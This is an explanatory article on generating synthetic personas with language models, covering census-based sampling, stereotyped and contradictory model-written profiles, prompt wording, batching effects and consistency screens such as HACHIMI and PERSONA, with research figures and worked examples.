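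1. A program draws scores for five personality traits, each from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It sorts each score into one of five bands, from "very low" to "very high", and replaces the band with a sentence such as "Curious and appreciative of art".
2. A probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of linked probability tables, draws age, sex, location, education, marital status and occupation. The tables come from censuses, administrative records and surveys.
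3. A language model receives these facts and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A second request to a language model turns that material into nine descriptions, which cover work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, plus one short and one long summary.

The second stage prevents married toddlers. A graphical model breaks a joint distribution into a chain of smaller ones, for example

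P(age, education, occupation) = P(age) × P(education | age) × P(occupation | age, education).

The program draws an age first, then an education that somebody of that age might have, then an occupation that fits both. The last step requires occupation figures for every combination of age and education, which official statistics often lack. The builder can then leave education out and use P(occupation | age), but this means assuming that education makes no difference to occupation among people of the same age.

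Such a model could produce a surgeon who left school at 15. Greco and colleagues describe the model behind the American collection as encoding "selected joint distributions", so other combinations of attributes may rest on an assumption of this kind. A buyer can therefore learn little from a phrase like "grounded in census data" about whether a particular pair of attributes fits together. A later section covers an audit of the Korean collection that tests this.

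Converting a value from one form to another can also introduce an error. In NVIDIA's worked example, a person scores 55 for agreeableness and is labeled "average", although the accompanying table starts "high" at 55. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, but a profile with the same mismatch would describe one trait in two conflicting ways.

### How much the model writes

Censuses don't record what people cook or how they feel about their jobs, so a model usually supplies these details. Li and colleagues tested how these additions affect simulated opinions by having models answer as the profiled people in simulated US presidential elections. They used profiles from the four grades described earlier, which run from bare census facts to free descriptions. The more of the profile a model had written, the further left the results moved from the real ones. With the fullest descriptions,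 states that reliably vote Republican went to the Democratic candidate. Answers to more general opinion questions also shifted.

The census facts came from the same population throughout, so the wrong mix of ages or regions cannot explain the growing error. The model-written prose must have introduced it. If a model adds community gardens and a love of learning to the profile of a Republican-leaning farmer, a model that later answers as him can draw on those details as well as his farming.

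Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, show where such details may come from. They assigned five open models one kind of trait, such as an occupation or a political position, and measured the traits they had not assigned. Some of these followed stereotypes. For example, a sad person also came out as introverted and less conscientious. Where no stereotype applied, the models tended to default to a person who was happy, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience, and in most models slightly left-wing. The longer a profile is, the more chances a model has to add these default traits.

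Free text can also turn a neutral fact into a character trait. As a comparison, Ye and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes a first-person life story from a few survey fields. In their example, the model turns the field for race into "I'm a Black woman, and that shapes how I read a room" and a low income into careful thinking, though the survey recorded neither her social instincts nor her spending habits.

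Instructions against stereotyping may not help much. NVIDIA tells the model in its prompts to avoid stereotypes, but also to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions and never mention it directly. A profile could then omit the word "Hispanic" but keep a stereotyped detail such as a grandmother's recipes. NVIDIA doesn't report how often this happens, and searching the profiles for group labels would miss every case.

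### How later text loses earlier facts

A language model keeps no separate list of facts about the person, and "never married" may be two words among the several hundred written so far. If the profile then describes a Sunday family lunch, the model becomes more likely to mention a husband. The marital status near the top usually prevents this, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

Long profiles give the model more opportunities to slip. If each new sentence has a probability p of contradicting something earlier, and the sentences are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction in n sentences is

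1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence independently has a 1% chance, p, of contradicting an earlier one. The chance of at least one contradiction is then about 10% in a profile of 10 sentences, 39% in one of 50 and 87% in one of 200. p probably rises with length, because each new sentence has more earlier ones to agree with. Better models have a lower p, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepPersona* that contradictions have become rarer as models have improved, but people also ask better models for longer profiles.

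How much text the model writes at a time matters too. In one-pass generation, it writes the whole description in reply to a single prompt. This takes little compute and the text usually flows well, but no one can correct an error before the model builds on it. For example, if the second paragraph mistakenly mentions a husband, the third may give him a job.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues build each profile one field at a time. They draw age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables, because a model choosing these itself defaults to the majority culture. The model then infers the person's values, derives an attitude to life from them, invents one to three life stories, and infers hobbies from the stories. The program then picks further attributes from a tree of about 8,500, and the model fills in each one based on the profile so far. Half of the chosen attributes are closely related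 to the core facts, 30% less closely, and 20% only remotely. This mix is meant to keep a nurse's profile, for example, from being entirely about nursing.

Generating a profile in short steps makes it easier to check each detail as it is added. But when personal values come from age and occupation, life stories from those values, and hobbies from the life stories, this order can carry one stereotype through all of them, producing a profile that is consistent but still describes a type.

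A step can also contradict a fact it was never given. The prompt that NVIDIA prints for its fourth stage includes age, cultural background, hobbies, skills, career goals and personality, but has no fields for marital status or occupation. Unless the third stage happened to mention that a woman is divorced, the fourth could describe her going on holiday with her husband. The same prompt sensibly leaves out career goals for anyone under 16 and hobbies for anyone under six.

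The third way is a long interview, in which the model answers a series of questions as the person and the transcript serves as the profile. This can produce much richer material than a form, but it also produces the longest text of the three, and a careless question can introduce a false fact. If the interviewer asks a woman who never married how she met her husband, the model may well invent an anecdote about him.

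### Several people in one request

Generating ten people in one request saves time and money, but the model then writes each person with the previous ones in its context. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, measured the effect with 2,000 profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, supplied 19 facts and opinions for each participant, such as income and trust in institutions. The models did this either one person at a time or ten at a time, with everything else the same.

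Robinson then looked at the correlations between answers within each country. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two answers are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The table shows the average over all 171 pairs of answers.

| | Error, one at a time | Error, ten at a time | Average strength, one at a time | Average strength, ten at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.360 | 0.459 |
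| Llama | 0.187 | 0.415 | 0.355 | 0.596 |

Among the real participants, the average strength of the links between answers was 0.193. The models exaggerated these links even when they simulated one person per request, and did so much more when they simulated several people in the same request. The strongest real links were mostly also among the strongest simulated ones. If rich people trust parliament slightly more than others do, the simulated rich people trust it much more, which is close to what stereotyping means.

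A second experiment shows that the profiles earlier in the text cause part of the distortion. Robinson gave the models nine completed profiles and had them generate only the tenth. All ten had the same demographics, and each of the nine included a body mass index and daily minutes spent sitting. In one version the heavier people sat more, and in the other Robinson rearranged the same numbers so that they sat less. Across the generated tenth profiles, the correlation between body mass index and sitting time went from 0.96 in the first version to −0.67 in the second for Qwen, and from 0.84 to −0.33 for Llama.

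Separate requests also have a drawback. When Robinson hid the earlier people's answers from the model, the correlations improved but the distribution of answers to each question got worse. Access to those answers apparently helps a model vary its own. Similarly, Salminen and colleagues got nearly identical people from repeated single requests and more varied ones by asking for a list of thirty.

The experiments covered answers to survey questions, not whole profiles, but the same applies when a model writes ten biographies in one reply. If the first three nurses are women, the fourth is more likely to be a woman too. Sampling the structured attributes outside the model and then sending one request per person avoids most of the dilemma, because the sampling sets how common each attribute is. Hobbies, stories and anything else the model invents may still be too similar across profiles.

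### How the prompt names the group

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether changing a prompt's wording reduces stereotypes. They studied 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (female, male and non-binary). Five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for each group, 100 times per prompt.

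Lutz and colleagues assigned the role in three ways. A direct prompt began "You are a Hispanic woman", a third-person prompt began "Think of a Hispanic woman", and an interview prompt showed an interviewee who had already answered questions about gender and race. They combined each of these with three ways of naming the group, making nine types of prompt: a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), an ordinary description ("a Hispanic woman"), or labelled categories ("a person of race 'Hispanic'").

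The researchers counted the words that appeared significantly more often in profiles of one group than in profiles of White or male people. Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models, and also made "resilience" and "strength" rarer in Black profiles and "heritage" and "culture" rarer in non-White profiles generally. Results were worst overall for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people.

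The wording had its most striking effect on which language the models wrote in. Every prompt was in English, but many of the Hispanic self-descriptions were not. The table gives the percentage of non-English texts for prompts with an ordinary description such as "a Hispanic woman".

| Role format | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 32B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 8.3 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 36.5 |
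| Third person | 2.8 | 74.2 | 3.8 | 98.8 | 69.5 |
| Interview | 12.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With surnames, the figure never rose above 0.2%. The highest figures may overstate the problem, because some of the texts only mixed Spanish into English and the language detector had to choose one language for each. Still, changing the format cut OLMo 32B's figure from nearly 100% to zero.

One weakness of the word counts is that Lutz and colleagues had no human texts for comparison and treated any systematic difference between groups as a fault. A prompt that made the model ignore race would have scored perfectly. Their second test helps because it used real opinions. The models answered 100 survey questions as members of eight of the groups, and the researchers measured how far these answers were from those of real Americans. For the best model, OLMo 7B, the interview format reduced the average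 distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group explicitly. With surnames it stayed at 0.14. The interview format therefore improved both the descriptions and the opinions, while surnames improved only the descriptions.

Surnames can also cause contradictions. Some models treated a surname common among Black Americans as French, and in one text "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" was a history enthusiast from Paris. If the structured fields list him as born in Florida and never having left the state, the text contradicts them. Anyone generating profiles from names should also state the nationality, and afterwards compare the text with the fields.

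Using a bigger model did not help. Llama 70B and Gemma 27B did worst on both word counts and variety, while OLMo 7B did best. In 88% of cases, Llama 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single survey answer, which leaves almost no disagreement within a group. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one may respond differently to the same wording. Comparing a direct prompt with an interview on a hundred profiles is an easy way to find out.

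### Contradictions that appear only in use

A model can contradict even a flawless profile once it starts answering as the person. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, cite simulated patients with depression who are "cured" after a few exchanges with a therapist and so no longer match their profiles.

They measured this in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, with models playing a student, a patient and a partner in everyday conversation. A model judge compared pairs of texts and returned J = 1 if they were consistent and 0 if they were not. For a profile P and the simulated person's lines r₁ to r_T, the first two measures are:

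Prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ), the share of lines that agree with the profile.

Line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ), the share of lines, from the second onwards, that agree with every earlier line.

Because the second formula takes the minimum, a line that conflicts with just one earlier line scores 0. The third measure, question-and-answer consistency, uses questions about the person, such as whether she enjoys crowds. It is the share of answers inferred from the conversation, turn by turn, that match the answers in the profile. This can catch a gradual change that isn't apparent from any single line.

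The table shows the average prompt-to-line scores.

| Role | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Conversation partner | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Line-to-line scores were higher in most cases, and seven of the nine were 0.9 or above. The models' lines were mostly consistent with their earlier lines in the conversation, even when they no longer matched the profile. Someone who reads only the transcript would therefore miss many of the failures.

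Abdulhai and colleagues then used the prompt-to-line score for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates conversations and is trained to make high-scoring lines more likely. Llama 8B's score rose by 58.5% in everyday conversation, 20.6% when playing a student and 37.6% when playing a patient. These must be relative gains, since adding 0.585 to 0.62 would exceed the maximum score of 1. If the model started from the scores in the table, it ended at about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The improvement persisted in longer conversations, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples achieved less.

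The judge supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the model may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. However, the judge agreed with people more often (77% or 80% of the time, in the paper's two sets of averages) than people agreed with one another (69% or 73%). Human raters also reviewed ten conversations from the trained model and confirmed the improvement.

A patient who mentions her anxiety in every line can score high on consistency because she never contradicts a profile that calls her anxious. The same is true of a student who talks only about his learning style. Training for consistency could therefore reward stereotypes, though Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure this. They acknowledge that their method may penalise legitimate change, such as when a patient slowly gets better or somebody is persuaded by an argument.

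How stable a person seems also depends on the task. Reusens and colleagues had models answer questionnaires, write essays and social media posts, and chat. They measured how evenly a model's outputs were spread over the possible labels for a trait, on a scale from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (an even spread). A person who comes across as happy nine times out of ten and sad once scores 0.47. Questionnaires, essays and posts gave the most stable results. In chat, the traits in the profile were no more stable than traits it left out.

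Some of that instability comes from replies that took no position, because Reusens and colleagues counted a neutral reply as a random one. A conservative has little reason to mention taxes when asked about music, for example. Still, when profiles are tested with a questionnaire and then used in a chatbot, the questionnaire will make them look more dependable than they are.

When the profile leaves out a fact, the model has to invent it during use, as Liv's shifting family background showed. Whoever plans the pool can reduce this by listing the questions the synthetic respondents or test users will face, and adding a field for each fact the answers depend on. For example, profiles for testing a family app need a field for the number of children, but profiles for a broadband survey probably don't.

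### How many profiles to generate

To allow for the profiles that screening removes, divide the number wanted from each group by the share that passes:

profiles to generate = profiles wanted ÷ pass rate.

Suppose the final set needs 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and 80% of the first group's profiles pass screening but only 50% of the second's. The first group needs 900 ÷ 0.8 = 1,125 profiles and the second needs 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200. Enlarging both groups by the same factor would leave them in the wrong proportions after screening, as the table shows.

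| Plan | Generated (first + second group) | Expected to pass (first + second group) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate calculation for each group | 1,125 + 200 | 900 + 100 |
| Same total, split nine to one | 1,193 + 132 | 954 + 66 |
| Twice as many of everyone | 1,800 + 200 | 1,440 + 100 |

The second plan produces more than enough profiles overall, but a third too few for the smaller group. Filling the gap with surplus profiles from the first group would let the screen change the makeup of the population. The third plan fills both groups but produces 540 good profiles that aren't needed.

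Pass rates vary from task to task and can only be estimated from a trial run. Greco and colleagues report that 96,500 of 300,000 candidates passed in an NVIDIA project that generated database queries, not people. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If 25 of 50 trial profiles pass, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%, and at 40% the second group would need 250 profiles instead of 200.

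Even when the pass rate is known, extra profiles are needed to allow for chance. With 200 profiles and a pass rate of exactly 50%, the group reaches 100 only about half the time. Generating about 225 raises the chance to 95%, and the first group needs about 1,155 to have the same chance. If the final set has quotas for combinations such as older men in rural areas, each combination needs its own calculation.

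A low pass rate in one group may mean that the model writes worse profiles of that group, in which case generating more of them is reasonable, though expensive. It may also mean that the screen is rejecting good profiles because the people in them are unusual. Extra profiles would then restore the group's numbers but not its variety, since the same kinds of people would fail again. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove rare cases in this way and advise checking rejected records as well as accepted ones. Reading thirty of the group's rejected profiles before generating another hundred will often show which explanation is right.

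## Rejecting profiles that contradict themselves

A screen for contradictions can accept a profile that no real person could fit, or reject one that describes an unusual person. Wrong rejections are harder to notice, because a later reader may find a contradictory profile that stayed in the pool but won't see the profiles that were removed.

The three main kinds of check are written rules about the structured attributes, pairwise comparison of the profile's statements, and a model judge that reads the whole profile. Running them in that order saves money because rules cost almost nothing and no model has to read the profiles that the rules remove.

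### Written rules

A written rule is a line of code that compares fields. For example, if the marital status is "never married", the wedding date must be empty. A computer can apply hundreds of such rules to a large pool of profiles in minutes and report which rule a profile broke.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) describe an unusually full set of consistency rules in *ProfileFoundry*. Their program generates profiles of adults with linked households, employers and life events, and they have published 100,000 of these profiles for eight countries. Some of the rules are matters of logic, so they cannot exclude a real person. For example, no event may come before the person's birth, and the latest house move must lead to the current address.

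Other rules set limits on what is plausible. In this program, nobody has a bachelor's degree before 21 or a doctorate before 25, and nobody aged 55 or over lives with an unmarried partner. Real people break all of these limits, and unmarried couples over 55 are not rare. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that such limits are assumptions and not demographic facts. They also report separately whether profiles pass the rules and whether the pool resembles a real population.

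The program applies most of these limits while it generates people, but a screen that applied them afterwards would exclude the same people. The program makes some combinations less likely without forbidding them. For example, it multiplies the probability of widows and widowers under 40 by 0.05. A screen can similarly reject only impossible profiles and send improbable ones to a closer check.

Rules can check only the information in a profile's fields. The profile of Ruth Halvorsen, the invented physics student from the first section, lists her as "never married" in a field but mentions a late husband in the prose. A rule can't catch this contradiction unless another program first extracts her marital history from the prose. Rules also miss any contradiction that their author did not think of.

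### Comparing statements in pairs

Checking prose requires a program that can compare what sentences mean. A natural language inference model takes two sentences and estimates how likely it is that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Liu and colleagues used one such model, RoBERTa-large-MNLI, to measure how varied a set of generated statements was. A user can also screen a profile with this kind of model by splitting its prose into short statements, rewriting each field as a statement, and testing every pair for contradictions.

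The number of pairs grows much faster than the profile. With n statements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 statements and 1,225 for 50. Even a very accurate program then raises many false alarms. Suppose it wrongly reports a contradiction in one harmless pair out of every 1,000, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless profile is

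1 − 0.999^(number of pairs),

or 17% for 20 statements and 71% for 50. Rejecting every profile with an alarm would therefore remove most of the long ones. An alarm is better used to select a pair of statements for a closer look.

Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that need three statements. Suppose a profile contains these:

- She is 40.
- She gave birth to her only child at 30.
- Her only child has just turned 18.

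Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, because the child would be 10.

### A model that reads the whole profile

A model judge receives all three statements together and can work out the child's age. It can also use general knowledge, for example to detect that someone cannot commute daily by bicycle from Ohio to an office in Oregon. This method requires at least one model request per profile, and the judge can still miss a conflict between distant parts of a long text.

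A more serious weakness is that a model asked whether a profile is consistent may in effect judge whether it is typical. The judge probably shares the stereotypes of the model that wrote the profile, so it may treat a 71-year-old in a physics laboratory as a mistake.

The prompt can reduce this risk by requiring the judge to quote the conflicting statements and explain why no real person could fit all of them. It can also offer a separate verdict of "unusual but possible", which does not lead to rejection. It should state how to treat borderline cases, such as the uninsured high earner.

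### Rejecting, resampling and repairing

When a check finds a contradiction, the user can discard the profile, have the model regenerate the faulty part, or have it edit the faulty sentence. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, regenerate the faulty part. They produce long life stories by interviewing a base model, one without assistant training. The model answers up to ten open questions, beginning with a request for a life story.

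A second model, such as Gemini 2.0 or GPT-4o, checks each answer before the interview continues. This critic rejects an answer only for a strict factual inconsistency or for obviously incoherent text. A narrator who was born and raised in California, for example, cannot later claim to have always lived in another state. Incoherent text includes computer code, remarks by other speakers, and an interviewee who starts asking the questions. The critic is not instructed to reject odd or unpleasant answers. After a rejection, the base model answers the same question again.

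The method extends one that Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) described in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They asked the model only to talk about itself and collected about 10,000 shorter stories. People inspected those stories by hand, which is hard to do for a larger collection. With the automated critic, Kang and colleagues produced about 40,000.

Replacing single answers also requires generating far fewer answers than discarding whole stories. Suppose each answer independently has a 90% chance of passing. A story of ten answers then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing. A program that checks only finished stories has to generate about 29 answers for every ten it keeps (10 ÷ 0.35), while one that replaces single answers generates about 11 (10 ÷ 0.9).

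Replacing one answer keeps the person, so it also does less harm to the mix of people. When a program discards a whole person, the next one it draws is probably more ordinary.

Repairing a sentence needs the least new text, but someone has to decide which of the conflicting statements to change. Ruth's profile becomes consistent if the prose no longer mentions her husband or if her marital status changes to "widowed". If the status came from a census draw, changing it distorts the proportions the draw was meant to produce, so the prose should change. A model told only to fix the inconsistency may choose the most typical details and turn the elderly student into a retiree. Locking the sampled fields prevents this. The repaired profile then has to go through every check again, because a new sentence can conflict with an old one.

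### How HACHIMI works

*HACHIMI* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) generates fictional school students for testing educational software and simulating surveys. Its developers used it to produce a million profiles with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. It combines written rules, a model judge and repair in five steps.

1. A scheduler sets quotas for grade, gender and school achievement, and opens an empty slot for each student, such as a girl in Grade 8 with low marks.
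2. Five agents, which are language model programs with separate instructions, fill the slot. They cover personal details, school subjects, personality and values, social life and creativity, and mental health. All of them write to one shared draft, so later agents work from the earlier text.
3. A validator checks the draft against 15 rules. For each violation it returns the rule's code, the fields involved, the agent responsible and a hint for correcting it.
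4. The responsible agents rewrite their own fields, and the validator checks again. If a profile still fails after three rounds, the program drops it.
5. A program compares short numerical fingerprints of the texts and discards near-duplicates.

The table summarises the rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Age fits grade, give or take a year | Contradiction |
| R2 | Stages of psychological development fit age | Contradiction |
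| R3 | Strong and weak subjects are both listed and do not overlap | Contradiction, completeness |
| R4 | Eight creativity ratings vary, and low feasibility rules out a high rating for proposing solutions | Contradiction, variety |
| R5 | Good health in the values text rules out severe impairment in the mental health text | Contradiction |
| R6 | The student's identifier follows a fixed spelling pattern | Format |
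| R7 | No required field is missing or empty | Completeness |
| R8 | The values text rates all seven required values | Completeness |
| R9 | The creativity text rates all eight skills and has a summary | Completeness |
| R10 | The mental health text covers mood, happiness, risks, background and support | Completeness |
| R11 | Values, social life, schoolwork and mental health support one another and do not obviously conflict | Contradiction |
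| R12 | No heavy clinical terms, such as "bipolar disorder" | Wording |
| R13 | No mechanical repetition or list-like prose | Wording |
| R14 | Each of the three long texts is a single paragraph | Format |
| R15 | Achievement is one of four fixed labels | Format |

Only six of the fifteen rules deal with contradictions. Ordinary code can check R1 or R3, but R11 requires a reader. Jiang and colleagues call the validator rule-based, but the prompt in their appendix gives all fifteen rules to a language model, so at least part of the validator is a model judging profiles against a detailed checklist.

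The benefit was measured by comparison with 10,000 profiles that the same model wrote in a single pass each, without the separate agents, validator, quotas or removal of duplicates. A separate program scored these and 10,000 HACHIMI profiles.

| | One pass | HACHIMI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profiles with a hard error | 12.03% | 0.00% |
| Profiles with a warning | 25.33% | 0.82% |
| Near-duplicate pairs | 157 | 0 |

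The totals do not separate contradictions from other faults, so neither row gives a rate of contradiction, and the first row's drop from 12% to zero does not measure a drop in contradictions. Hard errors include a child who is far too old for her grade, but also a missing field, a misspelt identifier or a text in two paragraphs. Some real conflicts, such as "excellent health" next to strong negative symptoms, count only as warnings.

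The zero is also unsurprising, because the generator was built to satisfy rules very similar to those in the scoring program, and a profile that kept breaking them never entered the pool. The result shows that the loop works as designed, but not that the profiles are free of contradictions for which nobody wrote a rule. The one-pass version also differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the validator.

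The sample profile in the paper describes a student's achievement as "low" and explains this as the bottom half of her school. Under R15, "low" means a rank between the top 30% and the top 50%, and the label for the bottom half is "poor". The mismatch may be a slip in the translation from Chinese, but if it was in the original, R15 should have caught it.

### When a consistency check enforces a stereotype

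A harder test is whether the profiles resemble real students. Jiang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answer survey questions as the profiled students. They divided real and simulated students into the same 16 groups by achievement, gender and psychological risk, then correlated the real groups' average answers with the simulated groups' averages. On PISA 2022, an international survey of school students, the correlation for confidence in mathematics was at least 0.95 in all five world regions. It was only 0.09 to 0.13 for psychosomatic symptoms and ranged from −0.37 to 0.12 for life satisfaction.

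The validated profiles did better than the one-pass profiles on many school subjects. For how easy students find mathematics, the correlation rose by 0.27 to 0.29. But removing every hard error did not make the students' well-being more realistic. Results on symptoms barely changed, and on life satisfaction the validated profiles did clearly worse in Latin America and the Middle East.

HACHIMI's instructions may be part of the reason. If a student's achievement is "low" or "poor", the prompt forbids the model to give her a low risk of both depression and anxiety, or high ratings for both her mental state and her happiness. A student with "poor" achievement must also have at least three middling or weak ratings among seven values, which include moral character. Since "low" begins just below the top 30%, the rules on mental health would cover 70% of the students in a real school.

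The generated texts followed these instructions closely. In a sample of about 150,000 profiles, achievement correlated at 0.77 with the ratings for values, 0.84 with mental health and 0.90 with creativity. Jiang and colleagues count this as a success because the descriptions match the intended achievement level. They call very low achievement with great happiness and little psychological risk an unrealistic combination. But a child can do badly at school and still be kind, cheerful and inventive, so a profile like this doesn't contradict itself. A pool made under these rules will have very few such children.

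Kang and colleagues, whose critic leaves the content of an answer alone, found a clearer benefit from consistency. They generated life stories with and without the critic, then had the model Mistral-Small answer a survey as the people in them, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. They compared the simulated answers with real ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two sets match, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the scale. With the critic, the distance was 41% smaller for Democrats and 54% smaller for Republicans.

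These improvements are large, but they come from one model and one survey, and the critic removed stray text, such as web page code, as well as contradictions. Web page code in the middle of a life story may well disrupt a model's answers more than a second birthplace does. Separating the two effects would require a third set of stories, in which the critic removed the stray text but left the contradictions.

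### Faultless profiles that a screen rejects

Suppose a pool of 1,000 profiles contains 120 contradictory ones and 880 sound ones, 80 of which are counter-stereotypical. A screen rejects 108 of the contradictory profiles and 44 of the sound ones.

| | Before | Rejected | Left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contradictory | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Sound, counter-stereotypical | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Sound, other | 800 | 24 | 776 |
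| Total | 1,000 | 152 | 848 |

The screen does well by the usual measures. It classifies 944 of the 1,000 profiles correctly and cuts the share of contradictory ones from 12% to 1.4%. But it wrongly rejects 25% of the sound profiles of counter-stereotypical people and only 3% of the other sound profiles. Counter-stereotypical people's share of the sound profiles therefore falls from 9.1% (80 of 880) to 7.2% (60 of 836). This makes the pool more stereotyped, although the screen was not designed to consider stereotypes.

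The general rule is that what survives is the generator's distribution multiplied by the chance of acceptance. If P(x) is how often the generator produces a profile of kind x, and a(x) is the chance that the screen accepts such a profile, then

P(x | accepted) = P(x) × a(x) / Σ P(y) × a(y),

where the sum runs over all kinds of profile and only rescales the result to 100%. If every kind has the same chance of acceptance, the mix does not change, however many profiles the screen rejects. If the chances differ, the mix shifts, and generating a larger pool will not correct it.

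The rule is simplest in terms of odds when there are two kinds of profile. Before the screen, there was one counter-stereotypical profile for every ten other sound ones. The screen multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 0.75 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.77. Each further screen multiplies the odds again, so after three screens with the same ratio, counter-stereotypical people would make up only 4.4% of the sound profiles.

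This is also why it helps to rewrite only the faulty part. If the structured attributes stay fixed and the model rewrites the prose until it passes, every person drawn stays in the pool, and the screen affects only which descriptions are kept. A limit on the number of attempts, like HACHIMI's three rounds, brings back some of the problem, because the people who are hardest for the model to describe are the most likely to run out of attempts.

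### A filter that may have rejected real people

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built 1,586 American profiles to test how well AI models adapt to people with different values. They sampled attributes from the individual records of the American Community Survey and asked GPT-4 whether each set was consistent. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the sets, which were replaced with newly sampled ones.

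The meaning of this figure depends on how the program sampled. If it took each set from one respondent's record, the combination belonged to a real person, and rejecting it would be an error unless the record contained a survey mistake or a change the Census Bureau had made to protect privacy. For a final pool of 1,586, the filter would have wrongly rejected roughly 150 real combinations, presumably the more surprising ones. If the program instead drew age from one record and income from another, it could have produced impossible people, and the filter was useful.

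The paper leaves unclear whether the program kept each survey record whole or mixed fields from different records. Castricato and colleagues chose the survey because its records come from real people, which suggests that they kept each record whole. But they also mention choosing attributes to make conflicts unlikely, such as a high income for someone under 18, and that precaution makes more sense if the program mixed records. Anyone who builds such a pool can avoid this uncertainty by storing the record number with each profile. Fields from a single record need checking only against whatever a program or model adds later.

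The two complete profiles in the paper show how hard it was to filter out contradictions. One describes a retired woman of 73 who has no children under 18 in her household but lives with related children aged 5 to 17. These details seem contradictory, but both could be true if the children are her grandchildren. The other describes a 10-year-old girl in third grade whose employment status is "unemployed", although official American statistics count people as unemployed only from the age of 16. A one-line rule would have caught this. According to the paper's flow chart, the consistency check came before the program filled in the missing fields, so it would have missed any error introduced at that later stage.

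Human screeners can reject even more profiles. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a pool that included some unusual people, to test whether models preserve the pool's variety. They sampled 2,000 combinations of attributes across 26 dimensions, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, then screened them by hand for completeness and consistency. They rejected 856, or 43%. Many of these were no doubt impossible or incomplete. But when screeners reject this many profiles, even a slight tendency to mistake unusual profiles for impossible ones can remove many of the people such a test needs.

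### Why unusual profiles fail more often

A screen that rejects only profiles with real mistakes could still make a pool more stereotyped, because models make more of these mistakes when they describe unusual people. Liu and colleagues tested this with short profiles that combined a group with an opinion. Some profiles were congruous, meaning that belonging to the group makes the opinion more likely. Others were incongruous, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending.

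The researchers took the opinions from Pew surveys, choosing those that most divided liberals from conservatives, Black people from White people, and women from men. Seven models wrote 50 statements for each profile, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with human raters' on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

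| Subject | All models, congruous | All models, incongruous | GPT-3.5, congruous | GPT-3.5, incongruous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Politics | 92.5 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Race | 89.1 | 81.2 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Gender | 82.8 | 78.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

The average gap across the three subjects was 9.7 percentage points. When the models failed, they sometimes expressed the group's stereotypical opinion, although the prompt had specified the opposite. GPT-3.5, the strongest of the seven models, had almost no difficulty with race and gender but failed on about one in six incongruous political statements.

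In a full profile, such a failure is a true contradiction. For example, the fields might describe a liberal who favours military spending, while the prose has her marching against it. Rejecting this profile is correct, but it still removes an unusual person from the pool. Suppose 10% of a pool are politically incongruous, each profile contains one political statement, and the models fail at the average rates in the table. A perfect screen would leave 75.9% of the incongruous profiles and 92.5% of the others, which lowers the incongruous share to 8.4%. The loss would be greater with several political statements per profile. The remedy is to keep the fields and have the model rewrite the prose.

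These models date from 2023, but a more recent paper, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026), points to the same problem in three small open models. The models received first-person backstories of real Pew survey participants and predicted the participants' answers. With the backstory alone, they were right only 27% to 29% of the time on average. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8%, which suggests that they gave the same answers whatever the backstory.

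Chu and colleagues then trained small additional components to keep the person's views in the model's working state throughout a conversation. Average accuracy rose to between 38% and 41%. One model reached 48.4% on politics but did slightly worse than before on religion. The scores cover all participants, not only those with unexpected opinions, so they support the explanation only indirectly. The models also have just 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading models of 2026 may handle unusual people much better. A user can test a model by requesting a hundred incongruous profiles and counting how many keep the assigned opinion.

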